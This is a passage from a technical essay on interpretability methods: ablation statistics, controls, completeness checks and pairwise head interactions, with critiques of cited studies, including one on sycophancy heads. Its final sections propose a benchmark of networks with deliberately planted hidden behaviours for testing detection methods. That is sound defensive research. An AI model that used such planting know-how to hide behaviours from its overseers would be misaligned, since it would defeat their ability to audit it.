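The joint effect needs a confidence interval. If its standard deviation across prompts is 1.2, its standard error is 1.2/√400 = 0.06 and the 95% interval is 1.80 ± 0.12. But if the 400 prompts are variations on 20 templates, they aren't 400 independent tests, so the investigator should average the effect within each template and treat the 20 averages as the data. With a standard deviation of 0.5 between templates, the standard error is 0.5/√20 = 0.11 and the interval widens to 1.80 ± 0.23. The interaction needs its own interval, calculated from each prompt's joint effect minus the sum of its six single effects.

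### Matched random controls

A matched random control has the same number of heads in each layer as the suspected set. Suppose the investigator ablates 999 such controls and none lowers the score by as much as 1.80. The p-value, which is the chance that a random set would do at least this well, is

(controls at least as damaging as the set + 1) / (controls + 1) = 1/1,000.

This applies to a single set chosen in advance. If the investigator tested 40 candidate sets, the simplest correction (Bonferroni's) would multiply the p-value by 40, giving 0.04. With 200 candidates it would give 0.2, and no set could pass, because 999 controls can't produce a p-value below 0.001. The investigator would need at least 3,999 controls to reach 0.05.

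Using only a few random sets as controls can easily mislead. Wang compared 24 heads from the copying community with five random sets. The median random set destroyed 5.6% of the copying, but one destroyed 36.1%. If one random set in 20 has an effect that large, a sample of five will include no such set 77% of the time.

Control sets should also match the tested set's layers. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that recognizes jets (sprays of particles from a collision) produced by top quarks. They proposed a circuit made up of six of the model's 16 attention heads. With the other ten zeroed, the model's AUC was 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the intact model and an average of 0.869 for 200 random sets of six. Eight of the 200 random sets did at least as well as the circuit, so the p-value is 9/201, or 0.045.

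These random sets matched the circuit only in size. The circuit has two heads in the first layer, three in the second and one in the fourth. Only 96 sets have that layout, so Rai and Ganguly could have tested every one.

Random sets are a weak comparison when a search has selected the suspected set for the damage it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) also compares the suspected heads with heads that the same search selects when it patches in random activations. If those heads do as much damage as the suspected ones, the search is probably just finding fragile parts of the model.

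Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) also matched their controls on damage in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. To find the heads in GPT-2 Small that become important once the three name movers are removed, they ranked every other head by how much its ablation effect grew after the removal. A documented backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time.

They then drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When they removed these sets instead, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

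### Sufficiency

The faithfulness test shows whether the set is sufficient. In the invented example, the six heads alone score 2.70, or 90% of the intact score.

A restoration test can answer a similar question. Its usual score is

recovery = (restored − altered) / (intact − altered).

This fraction is unreliable when the intact and altered runs have nearly the same score. In Rai and Ganguly's restoration tests, the two averages were 0.021 and 0.089, a difference of −0.068. Because this difference was so small, a shift of only 0.29 in the score gave their most important head a recovery of 4.25. Investigators should report the three scores along with the fraction.

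Restoring and removing components can also highlight different parts of a network. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, and finds that ablating a single head does the most damage in layer 0, while patching a single head has the most effect in layer 6.

### The completeness check

The six heads recover 90% of the score, but other heads may be able to do the same job. Wang and colleagues devised a check for this when they mapped the indirect-object circuit. As Chen and colleagues state it, the investigator removes the same subset K from the circuit and from the whole model, and compares what remains:

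incompleteness for K = |score of the circuit without K − score of the model without K|.

A complete circuit has a small gap for every K. The table continues the invented example.

| Heads removed | Circuit alone | Whole model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Head 1 | 2.10 | 2.99 | 0.89 |
| Heads 1 to 3 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| All six | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Removing three heads severely impairs the circuit but hardly affects the model, so something outside the circuit is compensating. The investigator can search again with those three heads ablated. If that search finds two more heads, the investigator has to repeat the whole protocol on the enlarged set with fresh prompts.

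In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues used a simpler check: they removed the whole circuit from the model and measured what was left. They chose it because earlier researchers had warned that sampling too few subsets can give unreliable results.

The simpler check can miss components that the full one finds. Suppose a behavior needs any two of A, B and C, and the proposed circuit contains only B and C. Removing both leaves only A, which isn't enough, so the circuit looks complete. Removing only B shows that the circuit is incomplete, because it now has only C and fails, while the model still has A and C and works. Similarly, for a circuit of 60 members from the 60-of-100 set, removing the whole circuit ends the behavior, but removing 1 to 40 of its members makes the circuit fail while the model still works.

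A circuit of six heads has 63 nonempty subsets, so the investigator can test them all. A circuit of thirty heads has more than a billion, so the investigator has to test a sample. A reasonable sample would include every single head, every group of heads with the same role, and random subsets of each size. Even testing every subset can't detect two components outside the circuit that cancel each other, because removing both makes no difference.

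Gong and colleagues applied a completeness test to the indirect-object circuit without its backups. Adding the heads they had found reduced the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the gap remained. They also removed the name movers while holding the newly found heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. The score then fell sharply, which shows that the model had been relying on those heads' response to the removal.

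### General damage

The investigator also has to check that ablating the set leaves unrelated abilities intact. In the invented example, ablating the six heads raises the prediction loss on ordinary text by 0.02 nats, compared with 0.03 for the median control, and doesn't change accuracy on arithmetic. The effect is therefore specific to the behavior, at least by these two measures.

Ablations that affect a behavior about equally can differ greatly in how much they damage the model overall. In GPT-2 Small, ablating Wang's five induction heads raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.09 nats. Ablating the other 25 heads in the community removed only slightly more of the copying but raised the loss by 0.31 nats.

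Closely related tasks make a better comparison than average loss, which is a coarse measure. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) screens for heads whose removal damages one family of prompts more than comparison families. Passing this screen shows that a head matters for those prompts, but the paper requires other evidence before assigning it a role.

### How the choice of ablation changes the result

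Suppose a head's activation is 12 when the answer is "Rome" and 8 when it is "Paris", and the head adds its activation minus 10 to the score for "Rome". On a Rome prompt it contributes 2. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Replacement | Activation | Contribution | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 12 |
| Average over both kinds of prompt | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Activation from a Paris prompt | 8 | −2 | 4 |

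All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Mean ablation removes the head's information about the answer. Resampling from a Paris prompt replaces it with the opposite information, which doubles the effect. Zero ablation also removes a constant 10 that the rest of the network relies on, which causes most of the drop. This is why Wang calls mean ablation the conservative choice.

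When resampling a whole set, the investigator must also decide whether the replacement activations come from the same prompt or different ones. If all six heads receive activations from one Paris prompt, together they promote "Paris", but if each receives an activation from a different random prompt, their signals partly cancel. The investigator should choose one procedure in advance, repeat the main tests with the other, and avoid calling a pair redundant or cooperating if the sign of its interaction changes.

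The sycophancy study *Gotta Catch them all* shows how much zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree in a real model. It reports the ratio of the zero-ablation effect to the mean-ablation effect for six selected heads in layer 22 of Gemma 2 9B. For what it calls passive affiliative sycophancy, the ratios range from 0.36 to 10.8. Head 11 has the second-largest effect of the six under zero ablation but only the fourth-largest under mean ablation.

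Replacing head 1's output with its average did nearly three times as much damage as replacing it with zero (the ratio of zero damage to average damage is 0.36). This conflicts with the study's claim that the head's average output can substitute for its contribution.

### Six pairs of sycophancy heads

*Gotta Catch them all* and Rai and Ganguly both publish tables of pairwise ablations, and both interpret a joint effect below the sum of the individual effects as redundancy. By the sign rule, redundancy should instead make the joint effect larger than the sum. Gong and colleagues confirm this for the best-documented backups. Ablating the three name movers alone lowered a score of 2.57 by only 0.28, but ablating them together with the eight backups had 1.9 times the summed effect of ablating each head individually.

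The sycophancy table covers six pairs. L22H9 is head 9 in layer 22.

| Pair | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Ratio | The study's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9, L22H3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| L26H6, L22H9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 | Synergistic |
| L26H6, L22H3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 | Synergistic |
| L22H10, L22H11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant |
| L22H9, L18H5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 | Strongly redundant |
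| L22H3, L18H5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 | Strongly redundant |

Swapping the labels would also be a mistake, because the score isn't additive. The study measures effects by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Suppose ablating either of two heads changes a logit by 0.1, so that each squared effect is 0.01. If the changes are in the same direction, ablating both heads changes the logit by 0.2, and the squared effect is 0.04, twice the sum of the individual effects. If the changes are in opposite directions, the joint effect is zero. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 2 for two heads that don't interact.

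All six ratios fall in that range. The published sums give most of the single effects, which are about 0.0095 for L22H9, 0.0085 for L22H3, 0.0065 for L18H5 and 0.0025 for L26H6. Ablating L22H9 and L18H5 together has an effect of 0.004, less than ablating either one alone. Ablating L22H3 and L18H5 together also has less effect than ablating either alone. Two heads that push in opposite directions would produce this pattern, while backups or heads along a single path normally would not. Together, the six ratios suggest that the three "synergistic" heads may simply push in the same direction, with L18H5 pushing against them.

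Ablating the study's six most important heads together produced only 17 to 24% of the sum of their individual effects. Cancellation could also explain this result, which otherwise looks like serial dependence. Ablating ten heads together produced 96 to 148% of the sum, as one might expect if the extra heads disrupted the cancellation.

An investigator can tell whether two heads interact by recording the change in the logits before squaring it. Gong and colleagues define the interaction as the logit change from ablating both heads, minus the changes from ablating each alone. If that vector is zero, the heads don't interact, whatever the KL ratio.

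### Fifteen pairs in a particle classifier

Rai and Ganguly's score is a difference in log probabilities, which suits the sign rule better. They report four large redundancies, all between heads in the same layer. For each of the fifteen pairs of circuit heads, their table gives the joint effect and the sum of the two single effects. The single effects can be calculated from these sums.

| Pair | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Single effect that equals the joint effect |
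|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1, L0H2 | 0.732 | 2.244 | L0H2 |
| L1H0, L1H3 | 0.738 | 2.236 | L1H0 |
| L1H1, L1H3 | 0.638 | 2.136 | L1H1 |
| L1H0, L1H1 | 0.638 | 1.375 | L1H1 |

In all four rows, the joint effect equals, to within rounding, the effect of ablating only the member that comes later in Rai and Ganguly's ranking of the heads by importance. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It would happen if ablating the second head in a layer accidentally restored the first. Rai and Ganguly ablate a head by setting its scaling weight to zero, and a program that reset the layer's weights before each change would produce this error. Only their code could confirm it, but until someone checks, the four values aren't evidence of redundancy.

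Even at face value, the numbers wouldn't be evidence of redundancy. Ablating L0H1 alone lowers the score by 1.513, so a joint effect of 0.732 would mean that also ablating L0H2 restores about half of the lost score.

The pairs from different layers don't have this problem. Ablating L0H1 together with any one of the four later heads in the circuit has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, by 0.31 to 0.44. Serial dependence explains this well. The later heads seem to use information that L0H1 supplies, so removing them matters less without it. Ablating L1H3 has an effect of 1.499 when L0H1 is working and 1.057 when it isn't. For L3H3, the effect falls from 0.545 to 0.212. In their own patching experiments, Rai and Ganguly also found that L0H1 strongly affects the outputs of these four heads.

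The shortfall probably isn't caused by the score nearing its floor. Ablating L0H2 and L1H3 together lowers the score by 2.250, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, 2.230. This joint effect is larger than those of three of the four L0H1 pairs, so if the score were near its floor, this pair should fall short too.

### Networks with an answer key

Investigators can confirm that a reported set is real, but doing so doesn't measure how often a method misses one. To measure that, they need networks whose full mechanism they already know.

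Gong and colleagues used the eight documented backup heads as ground truth. Their method had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablations and 0.665 for the best gradient method on the intact model. But only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, so a method can have a high AUC and still produce many false alarms. Their method's average precision, which penalizes false alarms near the top of the ranking, was only 0.557.

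The reference set of eight heads is also imperfect. Wang and colleagues originally picked these heads by their direct effects after ablating the name movers, and a score close to that original method reaches an AUC of 0.971. A new method can therefore score well against this set partly because it resembles the method used to pick the heads.

In a hand-built network, we know exactly which components produce the behavior, so we can check what a search method misses. Besides the jointly required and interchangeable pairs described earlier, Chen and colleagues built an additive pair, in which two heads contribute 1 and 1.5 to the output. They ran greedy, gradient and mask searches on all three pairs, and the heads that each search found and missed matched the theory's predictions.

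These toy networks can reveal misses but not false alarms. Both heads in each network belong to the mechanism, so a method that always returned every component would get a perfect score. Adding heads that don't affect the ReLU unit would make false alarms detectable. A third head and a second ReLU would add the two-of-three case, which single removal and single restoration both miss.

Compilers can also translate a short program into the weights of a transformer. This allows mechanisms with several steps, and the program provides a known answer to check results against. But compiled weights tend to be much tidier than trained ones, with a separate place for each variable.

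### Associative recall, where patching and ablation disagree

Small networks trained on artificial tasks are more realistic. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, trained four-layer transformers to look up values. Each prompt lists three key-value pairs, followed by a marker and one more token. With marker A, that token is the key to look up, while with marker B, the network must first reverse a fixed substitution on the token to recover the key.

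In one of these networks, Khemais copied the output of the first MLP layer from a run with one marker into a run with the other, which flipped 85% of the answers. Khemais then ablated the same site by editing its weights, and the network still answered 57% of the prompts correctly. Nearly all of its errors came from reading the displayed token literally. An investigator using only patching would conclude that this one site controls the choice of format, while one using only ablation might conclude that the network can often do without it.

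The results differ because patching depends on the difference between a component's activations in two runs, while ablation depends on its activation in one. Suppose the network answers correctly when a score is negative, and the score is −1. Three components each contribute −0.5 in this run and +1 in the other. Patching any one of them raises the score by 1.5, to +0.5, and flips the answer. Ablating one raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays correct. Ablating all three raises it to +0.5 and flips the answer.

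Some of the disagreement comes from counting flipped answers. Single ablations do change the underlying score, but only a third as much as patching does.

Ablating more components can even switch which prompts the network misreads. In another of Khemais's networks, ablating one first-layer head made the network misread 93% of the A prompts, while it still answered 96% of the B prompts correctly. When Khemais also ablated the MLP in the same layer, the network answered 99.7% of the A prompts correctly but misread 98% of the B prompts. Searches that assume further ablation never restores a behavior would go wrong on this network.

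If ablated components don't interact, adding up their separate contributions should predict the edited network's answers. Khemais also looked for a cutoff in measured interaction that would separate the ablations where this prediction works from those where it fails. In the first 14 ablations, the prediction worked whenever the interaction was below one value and failed whenever it was above another, and no ablation fell between the two. But nine of the 39 possible ablations in the five networks broke this rule, so the cutoff didn't hold even within the same networks. Larger interactions still went with worse predictions (rank correlation −0.83).

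These networks have a known task and known ways to fail, but their mechanism isn't known in advance. Khemais had to find the components by patching, and in a second task this found two at a recovery threshold of 0.25 and four at 0.15. The networks are therefore good for comparing methods but not for measuring what share of a mechanism a method finds.

### A benchmark for joint mechanisms

A benchmark for joint mechanisms would plant behaviors in many networks and vary how each network produces them.

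| What varies | Suggested values |
|---|---|
| Number of components carrying the behavior | 1, 2, 3, 10, 30 and 100 |
| Joint effect on the behavior score | 0.5, 1 and 3 logits |
| Interaction | Additive, any one enough, all needed, about half needed, parity |
| Location | One layer or several |
| Unit | Heads, neurons, or directions shared by many neurons |

The planted behaviors should be harmless, such as ending an answer with the name of a color whenever the prompt mentions a lighthouse. The difficulty of the search depends on how the components combine, so a dangerous behavior would add risk without making the test more informative.

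Finetuning a network to show a behavior doesn't by itself control which components carry it. The people building the benchmark could choose a set of components, freeze all other weights during finetuning, and randomly ablate some of the set, rewarding the behavior only when enough of the chosen components still work. Afterward they would have to score many subsets to check that the network had learned the intended arrangement, and look for contributions from components outside the chosen set.

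The benchmark also needs networks with nothing planted. These should have the same amount of finetuning on similar text, so that a method can't succeed just by detecting finetuning. The people running the methods shouldn't know which networks have something planted.

Each method's threshold should be set on half of the unplanted networks, so that the method reports a mechanism in 5% of them. The other half can then be used to check whether that rate holds. If that half has 100 networks and five false alarms, the true rate could be from about 2 to 11%. With 400 networks and 20 false alarms, the range narrows to about 3 to 8%. False alarms should be counted per network because a 5% rate per component would produce about 2,300 false alarms in a model with 46,080 components.

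At that fixed false-alarm rate, the main result is recall, the share of planted components that the method finds. The benchmark should report it separately for each combination of size, effect and interaction, since an average could hide a complete failure on one type. If a method finds the mechanism in all 40 networks of one type, its true miss rate for that type could still be as high as 7%.

Recall alone doesn't show whether an investigator could disable the behavior. If the behavior needs any 60 of 100 components, a method that finds 41 of them has a recall of only 41%, but ablating those 41 ends the behavior because only 59 remain. Finding one member of a backup pair gives a higher recall, 50%, yet ablating it leaves the behavior unchanged because the other member is enough to produce it. The benchmark should therefore also report how often ablating the components a method finds removes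 the behavior without damaging unrelated abilities.

### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

A method that misses a planted mechanism would probably miss a similar one that arose in ordinary training, but finding the planted one is weaker evidence that the method would find the other. Benchmark builders choose from a short list of interactions between components. Ordinary training could produce mixtures of these interactions, or components that can substitute for each other on easy prompts but are all required on hard ones. Those components may also serve other functions, which makes it harder to distinguish their role in the behavior from the general damage caused by disabling them. A mechanism planted by brief finetuning may also stand out from the rest of the network in ways that one learned throughout training does not.

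As with rare triggers, the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common hidden mechanisms are. Suppose a method finds 90% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of clean networks. If half of the networks in a benchmark have a planted mechanism, about 95% of the method's alarms are correct. If only one network in 1,000 has a hidden mechanism, the method raises about 55 false alarms for each correct one.

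Tests on ordinary models can partly check whether a method transfers. On eight models other than GPT-2, Gong and colleagues found that circuits completed with their method did better than those completed with the same number of random heads. This shows that the method finds something useful in those models, but without an answer key we can't tell what it missed.

Comparing the results of two methods with different weaknesses can give a rough estimate of how many components both missed, much as ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If one method finds 20 confirmed components, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. The two lists contain 25 different components, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes that the methods miss components independently. If both tend to miss the same kind, such as members of large threshold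 sets, the number missing will be higher than estimated.
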